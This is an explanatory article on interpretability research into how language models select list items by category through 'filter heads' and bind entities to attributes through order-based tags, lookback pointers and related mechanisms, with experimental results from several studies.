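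The layout of the list makes little difference. In Llama-70B, the score stays close to 0.8 when the destination list has seven items that don't match. In Google's Gemma-27B, the researchers moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. The 25 combinations scored between 0.760 and 0.852. An English query worked as well in a Thai prompt (0.852) as in another English one (0.824). Each score comes from about 500 prompts, so a difference that small could be due to chance. The query for fruit therefore can't depend much on the English word "fruit" or on the exact wording of the question.

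### A category, or the answer already found?

These results would also fit a less abstract explanation, in which an earlier part of the model has already found the cherry in the source list and the head's query just describes a cherry. The transplant would still select the peach, because the key at "peach" resembles a cherry more than the key at "scooter" does. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues recorded queries from source prompts that ask for a fruit but list none. The causality score was still 0.80 (410 of 512 pairs), so most of the effect doesn't depend on the source list containing an answer.

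When the source list contains an answer, the query can nevertheless carry some information about it. In some failed transplants, the model chose the item at the same position in the list as the source answer. For instance, if a cherry came first in the source list, the model would name the binder that came first in the destination list. This is probably because filter heads sit in several successive layers, so a later head's query may reflect the output of earlier heads. To weaken this effect, the researchers made several versions of each source prompt with the answer in different positions and averaged the queries. Averaging preserves what the queries have in common, including the category, and partly cancels information about order. It raised the causality scores by 7 to 10 points, and the researchers used it for the main results.

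A query for a category still differs from a predicate in a program, because the dot product gives every item a graded score instead of true or false. In most of the tests, only one item in the destination list meets the transplanted condition, so that item only has to resemble a fruit more than the other items do. A list with a borderline case, such as a tomato beside a peach, would show how sharply the heads separate fruits from other things.

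Adding two queries shows the effect of graded scores more clearly. The dot product is linear in the query, so the sum of two queries gives each item the sum of its two scores. Suppose the query for fruit scores "peach" at 4 and "bus" and "pen" at 0, while the query for vehicles scores "bus" at 4 and the other two at 0. The summed query then scores "peach" and "bus" at 4 and "pen" at 0, so a head that uses it should select anything that is a fruit or a vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested such sums on lists in which exactly one item met either condition. The model chose that item in 65% of cases (334 of 512). If the item was equally likely to meet either condition, a sum that preserved only one of them would have succeeded about half the time at most.

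The sum works like the logical "or" the researchers describe only if no item meets both conditions. An item that met both would score 8 and take most of the attention from items that met only one, whereas "or" would treat them the same. The test lists did not include such items.

### What the items contribute

The transplants change only queries. To test the keys, Sen Sharma and colleagues transplant the query for fruit, which would normally make the model answer "peach", and in the same run swap the keys of "peach" and an unrelated item, such as "phone", in the filter heads. The model then names the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). The value vectors are not swapped, so a head that finds the fruit key at "phone" copies the content of "phone". This confirms that the heads select an item by its key, regardless of its value.

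The match between queries and keys can also classify words outside any list. The researchers record the query q_c of one filter head for each of several categories c. For a word with residual-stream vector h, they then choose the category with the largest value of

q_c · W_K h.

This method requires no training, unlike an ordinary probe, which is a small classifier fitted to labelled activations. The paper tests it on 238 objects in 16 categories, using head 19 of layer 35 and vectors h from different layers. It reports strong accuracy and compares this with the accuracy of a simpler probe that uses the model's output vectors for the category names.

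On their website, Sen Sharma and colleagues apply filter heads to another condition, whether a statement is false. They split a text into sentences, add the question "Which of the above statements are false?", and look at where the heads attend. In their examples, the heads attend to the last tokens of the false sentences, such as one that names Christopher Nolan as the director of *E.T.* The model has to read a whole sentence before it can judge whether it is true, which would explain why the heads attend to the last token. The examples are selected and no error rate is given, so they suggest a use for filter heads but don't establish how reliable it would be.

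It is less clear what a filter head copies once it has selected an item. Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs instead of their queries, using two prompts with the same items in different orders. This raised the logits of both the item selected in the source prompt and the item at the same position in the destination list, so the heads may pass on both what the item is and where it is. They regard the experiment as somewhat inconclusive because replacing the output of an early filter head may also change the queries of later ones.

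### How much the model needs these heads

To test whether the model needs filter heads, the researchers removed their contribution by restricting their attention from the last token to a fixed marker at the start of the text. For each of six tasks, they removed the heads that the mask had selected for that task and compared the result with removing random heads. The model answered all of these prompts correctly when no heads were removed.

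| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the letter of the matching item | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

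Removing the 79 heads reduces the model's accuracy to roughly chance for a list of five when it has to name the matching item, and to well below chance when it has to give a letter. The ablated model therefore can't be choosing at random among the letters. It may favour one wrong answer, or it may answer with something other than a letter from the list.

Counting loses about nine points, and checking whether any item matches loses less than one. Transplants between tasks suggest that these two tasks work differently from the others. The heads for naming an item, the first match and the last match mostly work in one another's tasks, with scores of at least 0.70, but fail in counting. The counting heads work to some extent in the naming tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues infer that counting uses part of the same mechanism along with additional, unidentified parts.

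A filter head's attention weights sum to one. If it divides its attention equally among three buses, it copies the average of their values, which may be much the same as the value of a single bus. So even a head that attends to all the matching items may not pass on how many there are.

The figure for checking whether any item matches is harder to interpret, because the mask search found no set of heads that transplants well for this task, even when the source and destination prompts both belong to it. Removing the 21 heads that the search returned doesn't tell us much about whether the task needs filter heads, since they may be the wrong heads.

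Sen Sharma and colleagues also checked whether filter heads were a known type of head. Function vector heads pass on the task shown by a few worked examples in a prompt, such as translating a word. Only 7 of the 79 strongest function vector heads in Llama-70B are also filter heads. Transplanting the queries of function vector heads scored 0.002. Removing these heads lowered accuracy at naming an item to 88.3%, so they contribute something, perhaps the format of the answer. Induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what followed it earlier, scored 0.

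### When the question comes before the list

In the examples so far, the question comes after the list. A token can only receive information from earlier tokens, so the residual stream at "peach" can't contain anything about the question, and the model has to wait until the question to select an item. If the question comes first, the model can compare each item with it while reading the list, and record at that item whether it matches. The final token then only has to find the item marked as a match. Programmers make the same distinction between lazy evaluation, which computes a result only when it is needed, and eager evaluation, which computes it as early as possible.

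Llama-70B names the right item in 99.32% of prompts with either order. But when Sen Sharma and colleagues transplant queries between prompts that begin with the question, the causality score falls to almost zero. In Gemma-27B it is 0.055. The filter heads evidently have little influence on the answers to these prompts.

If the items carry marks, erasing the marks should lower accuracy. The researchers replaced the residual stream at each item with the one that the same word has in a neutral text with no question. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first, but stayed at 96.06% when it came last. So when the question comes last, the heads hardly need anything that the surrounding list has added to an item, and the vector for "peach" from an unrelated text is nearly as useful.

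Erasing a mark removes everything else that the prompt has added to the item, so the loss of accuracy could have several causes. Planting a mark on the wrong item is a stricter test. Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate it with the list watch, peach, truck, monkey, knife and two prompts that put their question first. One asks for the fruit and the other for the vehicle, so "monkey" is the wrong answer to both. The experiment has three parts:

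1. They record the residual stream at "monkey" in a prompt that asks for an animal. If the model marks matching items, this vector should contain a mark. They record the other items in prompts whose questions they don't match, for example "watch" in a prompt that asks for furniture.
2. They insert all these vectors into one of the two original prompts, at every layer. Now only "monkey" should carry a mark.
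3. They also copy the residual stream at the last two tokens from the other original prompt, at one layer at a time, to see at what depth the model settles on its answer.

When the copying in the third part is in an early layer, the model consistently answers "monkey", although neither prompt asks for an animal. When it is in a late layer, the model gives the answer to the prompt that supplied the last two tokens, which suggests that the answer is already present in those tokens. When the question comes at the end, inserting the recorded items makes almost no difference. This is expected, because the model processed those items before it reached any question and could not have marked them.

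The experiment shows that something the model adds at an item, under the influence of an earlier question, determines the answer. This may be a simple yes-or-no mark, but the recorded stream at "monkey" may also contain the fact that the prompt asked for animals, which a later component could compare with the monkey's category. Deciding between these possibilities would require finding the direction that carries the mark and inserting only that.

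The two mechanisms can operate in the same prompt. In Llama-70B, a query from a prompt that begins with the question still scores 0.398 when the researchers move it into a prompt that ends with one. The query therefore contains a fair amount of information about the category, even though the model hardly relies on it when the question comes first. Filter heads are thus one of at least two ways the model can find the fruit, and the order of the prompt affects which dominates.

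### Category directions within a head

The transplants and swaps exchange whole queries and keys, which contain much besides category. To test whether a smaller part is enough, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to each head's matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, leaving out the rotary encoding. They trained a mask to select singular components and transplanted only those from the source prompt. Transplanting components from the filter heads alone gave a causality score of 0.766 for objects and 0.752 for professions, so a few directions in each head can carry most of the predicate. But this decomposition starts from the weights and doesn't identify a direction for fruit or for vehicles.

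Lee and colleagues looked for such directions in two smaller models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Instruct. They used contrastive covariance, which subtracts the average query-key outer product of mismatched pairs from that of matched pairs. They wrote 2,000 prompts that each list at least five items from each of several categories and then name one category. In each model they chose the three heads that gave the items of the named category the most attention relative to all other items. This criterion is simpler than the learned mask because it depends only on where a head attends, not on how the head affects the answer.

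For each category, they took the query at the last token of the prompts that ask for it. They paired this query with the keys of items in the category to form matched pairs, and with the keys of all other items to form mismatched pairs. They did this for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, and all five resulting matrices had rank one. They treated the space spanned by the five directions as the head's category subspace.

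The queries and keys formed a cluster for each category when projected onto this subspace. The first principal component separated queries from keys. Along the second and third components, the queries for a category were arranged similarly to the keys of its items. With 13 categories, the keys again formed distinct clusters, and related categories were close together. For example, countries, states and cities were near each other, as were animals and birds.

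Some clustering is expected, because the method selects directions along which the average keys of the categories differ. But the method used only items sorted into separate categories, with no information about which categories are related, so the similarity of countries and cities must come from the keys themselves.

For the causal test, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 further prompts with five categories each. In every prompt, they swapped the category components of two keys, one from an item that matched the question and one from an item that didn't. This moved much more attention from the matching item to the other one than swapping a random five-dimensional subspace did. Some attention stayed on the matching item, so they conclude that the head also uses features their method did not capture. They also made these swaps in the filter heads of Qwen3-4B.

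### Why one direction per category is to be expected

Lee and colleagues call it interesting that every category has rank one, but this may follow from the definition of the contrast. It does not by itself show that a head represents "is a fruit" along a single direction. As noted earlier, a contrast has rank one for any property if every query is the same vector. The queries for one category do vary, but the definition still implies rank one as long as their variation is uncorrelated with that of the keys.

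Take only the prompts that ask for fruit. Let q̄ be their mean query, k̄⁺ the mean key of the fruits and k̄⁻ the mean key of the other items. Assume that every prompt has the same weight in both averages. The average of an outer product equals the outer product of the averages plus a covariance in the strict sense, which measures how the two vectors vary together around their means. If we call this covariance S⁺ for the fruits and S⁻ for the other items, then

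C⁺ = q̄ k̄⁺ᵀ + S⁺,  C⁻ = q̄ k̄⁻ᵀ + S⁻,

and the contrast between them is

ΔC = q̄ (k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ + (S⁺ − S⁻).

If the queries and the keys are uncorrelated within these prompts, S⁺ and S⁻ are zero, and the contrast has rank one, as it would with identical queries. A small correlation can also give a rank of one, because the rule for counting directions ignores whatever contributes less than 1% of the sum of squared entries. The rule therefore returns one whenever the squared entries of S⁺ − S⁻ add up to less than 1% of those of ΔC.

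For example, suppose a head has two dimensions and fruits differ from other items in both, with k̄⁺ − k̄⁻ = (3, 4). If the mean query is (2, 1), the rows of ΔC are (6, 8) and (3, 4). The second row is half the first, so ΔC has rank one. But the head uses both coordinates of the key, which add 6 and 4 to the average difference in score. The coordinates could represent different properties, such as being edible and growing on a plant. The method would combine them into a single direction because every query in the set uses the same combination of them.

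The assumption of uncorrelated queries and keys is plausible here. The named category comes after the list, so it can't have influenced the keys. The queries in one set are all for the same category and differ mostly in the items on the list and their order. Some correlation probably remains, since the transplants in Llama-70B showed that a query can reflect the place of the answer. But averaging over different places improved those transplants, which suggests that the information about category is in the part of the query that stays constant. Lee and colleagues do not report the size of S⁺ − S⁻, so the data may have allowed a higher rank than the one observed.

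Subtracting the mean query first, as a strict covariance requires, would not help, because it would remove the term q̄ (k̄⁺ − k̄⁻)ᵀ and with it the difference between fruits and other items. A more promising way to measure the rank would be to combine prompts about different categories in one matrix. The queries would then vary with the category, and the matrix would be a sum of terms like the one above, with a different mean query and key difference for each category. Its rank could show whether the head has an independent direction for every category or uses the same few directions for many.

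### What the swaps still show

The swaps test whether a subspace influences attention, whatever its dimension, so the argument about rank doesn't affect them directly. But the way the subspace is constructed makes some effect likely. If the lists contain the five categories in equal numbers, the key direction for a category such as fruit is its mean key minus the average of the other four means. The five directions add up to zero, so they span at most four dimensions, and any fifth would come from uneven lists or noise. Their span also contains the difference between any two category means, such as those for fruit and animal.

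If queries and keys are uncorrelated, swapping this subspace between a fruit and an animal therefore transfers, on average, the whole difference between their dot products with the query. A head that attends mainly to fruits when the prompt asks for them will usually give fruits a higher average score, and the swap transfers this average difference. We should expect attention to move somewhat even if the head has no single feature that means "fruit".

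The swaps do provide evidence about individual words in new prompts. If the keys of fruits varied widely around their mean in ways that affect the score, transferring only the difference between the category means would often fail to move attention from a particular peach to a particular horse. In the 1,000 test prompts, the transfer moved a substantial part of the attention, using about five of the head's 128 dimensions. So a small subspace, which the researchers derived from other prompts, holds much of what makes the head prefer one category to another.

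On this reasoning, the attention that doesn't move comes largely from whatever sets a word apart from the average of its category. That might be its position in the list, how typical a fruit it is, or a property that nobody has yet thought to contrast.

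## Tags that link an entity to its attribute

The link between the jam and box Z holds only in the current text, unlike a word's category. A model could record this link by giving both words in a pair the same tag, for instance one tag for "jam" and "Z" and another for "hat" and "O". A head could then find the right box by searching for the jam's tag.

This idea combines three claims: that models use such a tag, that the tag encodes the order of the pairs in the text, and that attention heads use it to select tokens. Each claim needs separate evidence, because an experiment can show that a tag exists without showing what it encodes or which component reads it.

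### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts such as "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." They number the pairs from 0 and propose that the model gives the k-th pair an abstract tag, the binding ID k, which doesn't depend on the words in the pair. The binding function Γ_E(e, k) gives the content of the residual stream at entity e, and Γ_A(a, k) gives its content at attribute a. For Bob and Thailand, these are Γ_E(Bob, 1) and Γ_A(Thailand, 1). To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag is also 1.

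According to this hypothesis, the answer depends only on the content and the tag, so the residual stream at "Thailand" doesn't need to contain anything about Bob. An alternative hypothesis is that the model copies Bob's name to "Thailand" and later searches for the name.

The researchers' first test, factorizability, separates these possibilities. They ran LLaMA-30B, a Meta model, on two texts with different people and countries. They replaced the activations at the first country in one text, across all layers, with those at the first country in the other, and kept the activations at the remaining tokens fixed. Suppose the inserted country is Japan, from a text about Carol. If its activations contained Carol's name, a question about Alice would no longer match that country. If they contained the tag 0, the model should place Alice in Tokyo. The results fit the tag explanation. The model's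 answer about the first person changed to match the inserted country, and its answer about the second person stayed the same. When the researchers also replaced the first person, the model linked the new person to the new country, and it gave all the options roughly equal probabilities when asked about the original person.

The other test, for position independence, checks whether the model finds the attribute by its location, such as by choosing the country closest to Bob. Rotary encoding handles position separately from content, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing anything else about it. They gradually swapped the two people's positions, and the model's answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which the researchers attribute to a preference for later attributes, regardless of the pair they belong to.

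This rules out retrieval by location, but not by a tag that encodes order. When the model first processed the text, it may have stored in the residual stream that Thailand belongs to the second pair. Moving the token afterwards would not change the stored order.

### Changing the tag but not the content

To edit the tags directly, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the binding functions simply add the content and the tag:

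Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),  Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k).

If this is right, averaging over many texts isolates the difference between two tags. The average vector at the second attribute minus the average at the first is b_A(1) − b_A(0), because the same countries can appear in either place and their contributions cancel. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's swaps the tags without changing the country each vector represents. The model should then associate Alice with Bangkok and Bob with Paris.

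The researchers estimated the differences from 500 samples. The table shows the share of answers that agree with the original text, corrected for the model's general bias toward some attributes.

| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
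| Random vectors at the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors at the people | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors at both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With two options, an edit that only destroyed the link would give about 0.50. Values near zero mean that the model almost always chose the other country. The random vectors have the same length as the tag differences, but they are a weak control. The double exchange is more convincing, since two edits that each reverse the answers restore them when combined. The answers therefore depend on whether the tags of a person and a country match, which is strong evidence that the model uses tags.

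The tags also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from other texts. Replacements from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88. Those from a task that lists all the entities before any attributes gave 0.87, so the tags don't depend on the two words of a pair being neighbours. Tags from questions about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and tags from biographies, whose attributes are several tokens long, gave only 0.47. Random vectors gave 0.31, which is about chance. Exchanging tags affected every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and it worked better in larger models. One question-answering task was an exception, where the model used a mechanism the researchers call direct binding.

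Tags can take values beyond a fixed set of vectors. In LLaMA-13B, the researchers created new tags by adding multiples of the measured differences. The model could usually distinguish two such tags when they were far apart, but its accuracy fell towards 50% when they were close. This suggests a continuous space in which distance matters, though the experiments don't show what the distance represents.

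### A direction for first, second and third

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tag stands for order of appearance. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and end with a question such as "Box Z contains the". They recorded the residual stream at the box label in the question for 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, the labels lined up along the first component in the order the boxes had appeared. They call this information the ordering ID, or order ID.

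Such a plot shows only a correlation, and models don't always use the information they hold. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that a probe could read the answers to factual questions from what a model stored about the previous entity, but the model didn't use this store to answer them. To test for a causal effect, Dai and colleagues pushed the label's vector along the component in equal steps and looked at the model's answer.

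In one text, the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order, and the question was about the first box. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", and four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". The researchers suggest that "map" repeated because each place in the order covers a range of the direction, so a step may end in the same range or skip one. Over many texts, each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps that its place in the order predicts.

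The published formula for this edit also quadruples the label's existing coordinate, so the edited vectors may lie outside their usual range. A second edit avoids this problem by adding the average difference, within the same subspace, between labels from the first pair and labels from a later one. It changed the answers in much the same way.

Order is easy to confuse with token position, since the third box comes later in the text than the second. To separate the two, the researchers put filler such as "I see that" in front of the text, which shifts every position without changing the order. The coordinate was highly correlated with order and almost uncorrelated with the length of the filler.

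Another test used texts that mention an apple and Box E without putting the apple in the box. The order coordinates of objects and boxes still corresponded almost as closely as in the original texts. The component therefore mostly records the order of mention, whether or not the text relates the two words. It can serve as a binding tag in the original texts because the third object is always in the third box.

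Other texts put several objects in the same box. Along the component, objects tended to be closer to their own box than to other boxes, which could mean that the component also reflects the relation between an object and its box. But objects mentioned later were also in boxes mentioned later, so order of mention alone would produce some of this pattern.

These edits are good evidence that a tag encodes order, but they apply only to the label in the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt edited words in the text before the question. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe how the order information interacts with binding IDs, or which circuit uses it. Models also retrieve attributes by means other than order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2026) describes how they combine positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

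### Pointers, addresses and payloads

A tag is useful only if the model can get it to the right tokens at the right time. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, propose a mechanism for this called the lookback. The model copies a piece of information, the source reference, to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to a payload that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the later token where the payload would be used. When the pointer and address match, an attention head copies the payload to that later token.

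In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the researchers, the model answers it as follows:

1. It tags Bob and the bottle as the first character and the first object, Carla and the cup as the second of each kind, and the two drinks as first and second drink.
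2. At "coffee", it stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup. These are the address. The payload beside them is the tag "second drink".
3. When the question comes, it copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. These are the pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the last token receives the tag "second drink".
5. This tag now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same tag at "coffee", where the payload is the word, and the model answers "coffee".

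The researchers tested whether Llama-3-70B-Instruct fetches a tag for the answer before it fetches the word itself. They used a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and copied the residual stream at the last token from this story into the original one. If the stream contained the word, the answer should change to "tea". If it contained the tag "first drink", the answer should be "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Copying any of layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". After layer 56, the result was "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore holds the tag for many layers before it retrieves the word.

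To test the address, the researchers used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the stream at each drink with the stream at the same drink in the reordered story, which swapped the tags but kept the words the same. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 changed the answer about Carla from "coffee" to "beer".

The researchers also exchanged the tags by replacing the streams at the characters and objects. If the streams at the drinks can change in response, the pointer and the address both change, so they still match and the answer stays the same. When the researchers kept the streams at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model chose the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34. As in the double exchange of binding IDs, the answer depends on whether two tags match.

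These tests show that the tag follows the order of mention, since the words didn't change. With only two characters and two drinks, they can't show whether the model represents order as a quantity, as the steps from coffee to stone to map suggest, or just gives the first and second items different labels. They also cover only models that do the task well. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered about 95% of questions about such stories correctly, compared with 72% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the researchers did not analyse further.

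In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in Qwen2-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. At the last token, layers 20 to 22 held the location of the object in question, and later layers held the answer. The location information came mainly from the image encoder, with the language model as a secondary source, and it extended into background areas around the objects.

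### How tags arise in training

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer with 37.8 million parameters to follow chains of assignments. A program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, and the model would have to give the value of w. Each program had 17 lines, including irrelevant assignments, and the chain to the answer had up to four steps.

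The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a number and was right about 12% of the time. Then accuracy jumped to 56%, because the model learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. Long chains tend to start there, so this shortcut often works. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, accuracy rose to more than 99.9%, and the model could follow a chain from any line.

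At the end of training, the model still used the shortcut when the answer was in the first line, copying the number to the last token in an early layer. It used the general mechanism for other programs. A correct answer about a bound value therefore does not prove that the model used a tag to find it.

The general mechanism carries the value from line to line. At the token to the right of an equals sign, the residual stream contained both the number the token stands for and the name of the variable on the left. The researchers found 10 principal components for the numbers and 26 for the names, as many as there are digits and letters. Swapping only these components between programs had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names. Here too the model uses a tag, but the tag is the variable's name rather than its place in the order, so a model trained on a different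 task can evidently learn a different kind of tag.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models on a simpler binding task. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" would be "tall", though the actual prompts used arbitrary tokens in constantly new pairings. The researchers computed the mean residual-stream vector at the final token separately for questions about the first pair and the second. To swap the tags, they subtracted one mean and added the other. They estimated the means on half of the entities and tested the edit on the other half, so it couldn't work by carrying a particular entity's identity. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the model gives the other attribute after the edit.

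The flip rate was 100% when any token could be an entity or an attribute, and 44% when every token had only one of these roles during training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies, although half of a five-token vocabulary is very little data for estimating or testing a mean. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data leads models to develop tags, because shortcuts based on particular tokens stop working. The implications are less clear for models trained on ordinary text, where words have typical roles but seldom exclusive ones.

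In another of their tasks, models had to complete patterns such as ABA with new tokens. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the models reached high accuracy long before editing their abstract representations could change the answer. As with the symbolic programs, the models learned a shortcut first. The models in both studies were small and learned only one task, so large models may develop tags differently.

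### Does attention read the tag?

All these experiments edit tags in the residual stream or in the outputs of attention heads, not in queries or keys. Feng and Steinhardt only speculate that some heads compare binding IDs, because the attention score is a form of product that could measure the distance between two tags.

If the model answers "coffee", some head has probably read from that token, since only attention moves information between tokens. But the head needn't have selected the token by its tag. It could have copied tags and words from several tokens, and a later feed-forward network could have found the match. Li and Webb show that a network can match tags without attention. A model with no attention heads, which received all the tokens at once, also had a flip rate of 100% on the binding task. Exchanging tags and observing the answer therefore can't establish that attention selects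 tokens by their tags.

Prakash and colleagues come closer with stories that also state whether Bob can observe Carla. They replaced activations with those from a story in which this fact was different. In layers 10 to 23, replacing the activations at the sentence that states the fact was enough to change the model's answer. After layer 31, replacing those at the question and answer tokens was enough. In between, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. They infer that the two places hold a pointer and an address that have to match. The failure of each replacement alone fits this well, but the success of both together is less informative. Together they replace all the information about who sees whom that the later tokens could use, which would probably work whatever the mechanism.

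The arithmetic of the attention score also limits what kind of tag a head can read. Suppose each key contains only a number s for its place in the order. For a given query, the score is then a constant times s, so the highest score always goes to the first or the last item, and no query can select the third of seven. A second coordinate solves the problem. If the key is (s, s²) and the query for place t is (2t, −1), the score is

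2ts − s² = t² − (s − t)²,

which is largest when s equals t. With places 0, 1 and 2, the query for place 1 gives scores of 0, 1 and 0. So although the answer changes when researchers move a vector along a single direction, a head that uses order to find an item in the middle of a list must read at least two. With only two pairs, one direction is enough, and so experiments with two people or two drinks can't reveal whether the model has the second. To find out, researchers have to look for order in the queries and keys themselves, as Lee and colleagues do.

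## Three routes to the bound entity: order, identity and direct pointer

Most of the evidence that models find an attribute by its place in the order comes from texts with two or three entity-attribute pairs. Gur-Arieh et al. tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that order works well at the two ends of a list but poorly in the middle. Models compensate by also using the identity of the entity in the question and a direct pointer to the answer.

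Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. Each clause contains one entity group. Tim is the query entity, which the question names, and tea is the target, which the model should return. Shortly before the model retrieves "tea", something in the residual stream at the last token has to single out the right group. The researchers consider three possibilities and describe each as a small causal model with one intermediate variable:

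- In the positional mechanism, the variable P stores the place of the group that contains the query entity. Here P = 4, and the model returns the target from the fourth group.
- In the lexical mechanism, the variable L stores the query entity. Here L = Tim, and the model returns the target from the group that contains Tim.
- In the reflexive mechanism, the variable R stores a pointer to the target. Here R = tea, and the model returns "tea" if it finds that word in the text.

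All three lead to "tea", so a correct answer can't show which of them the model used.

### Prompts on which the routes disagree

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh et al. pair this prompt with another one, which reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. They record the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt and insert it at the last token of the first. In the second prompt, Ann is in the second group and the answer is "pie", so the inserted vector should carry P = 2, L = Ann and R = pie. The model now has to use these values in the original text:

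| What determines the answer | Value in the inserted vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the group | 2 | jam |
| Query entity | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the target | pie | pie |
| None of these (the swap has no effect) | – | tea |

The answer therefore shows which route had the most influence. In the longer lists, the researchers let the three routes point to any of the groups. They write i_P, i_L and i_R for the groups selected by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, so in the example i_P = 2, i_L = 1 and i_R = 3. If the model names an entity from another group, they count the answer as mixed.

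In this design, the model would also output "pie" if the inserted vector already contained the answer instead of a pointer to it. A separate control addresses this possibility.

### Why some questions call for a pointer

The reflexive mechanism exists because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, though it can seem redundant, since it must identify the answer in order to find it. In "Tim loves tea", the residual stream at "tea" can contain Tim's name because "Tim" comes earlier. To answer what Tim loves, a head can search for Tim's name and find it at "tea".

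Now suppose the question is who loves tea. The answer is at "Tim", but the model processed that token without access to the word "tea" after it. A search for "tea" therefore can't lead to "Tim". Gur-Arieh et al. propose that the model takes a detour:

1. While it reads the clause, it copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea".
2. When "tea" appears again in the question, that token picks up the pointer from the earlier "tea".
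3. The last token receives the pointer from the question and uses it to find "Tim".

The direction of attention rules out the lexical route for such questions, but it doesn't prove that the model needs a pointer. The model could still use order, or it could copy the name itself to "tea" and fetch the answer from there. Experiments would have to show whether it does either.

### Ends and middle of the list

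The researchers tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. One of their ten tasks places objects in boxes. The other nine use groups of three entities, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument, and the model must give the third member of a group when the question names the other two. The researchers ran all nine models on the box and music tasks, but only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten, so the evidence is broader for these two.

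For each model, they made the swaps at the last layer before the vector at the final token contains the retrieved answer. In Gemma-2-2B, this vector carries the binding information in layers 16 to 18, so they used layer 18.

With 20 groups, the answer followed the positional mechanism almost exclusively when the inserted vector pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, this mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B. Of the two mechanisms that took over there, the reflexive one was stronger when the target came first in its group, and the lexical one when it came last. Both contributed when the target was in the middle of its group. This fits the argument about the direction of attention, because only a target that comes first cannot receive information about the other members of its group. The same pattern appeared in all nine models, though in the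 Qwen family the positional mechanism was more effective in larger models.

The figure of 20% understates the influence of order, since it counts only answers from exactly the right place. Many of the mixed answers came from groups close to i_P. If the inserted vector points to the tenth group, for example, the model may name an entity from the ninth or the eleventh. So the order signal is still present for the middle groups, but it is imprecise. Similarly, classifiers that the researchers trained on the residual stream easily recognised the first and last groups, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of groups.

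Longer lists also make longer texts, and the extra length could have caused the blurring. To check this, the researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as a list of 20. The results hardly changed, so the blurring depends mainly on how many groups the model has to keep apart. This also explains why order alone seemed sufficient in the earlier experiments on binding IDs and lookbacks, whose texts had at most one middle group.

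Accuracy stays above 98% as the number of groups grows, even though the positional signal blurs and the models rely on it less, according to the slides for Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's conference talk, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*. In an unmodified prompt, all the routes lead to the same group, so a sharp lexical or reflexive signal can correct a blurred positional one. When the researchers constructed swaps in which the positional signal agreed with one of the other two, the model consistently chose the entity both signals pointed to. The shares from the main experiment therefore show which signal prevails when the signals conflict, which doesn't happen in ordinary prompts.

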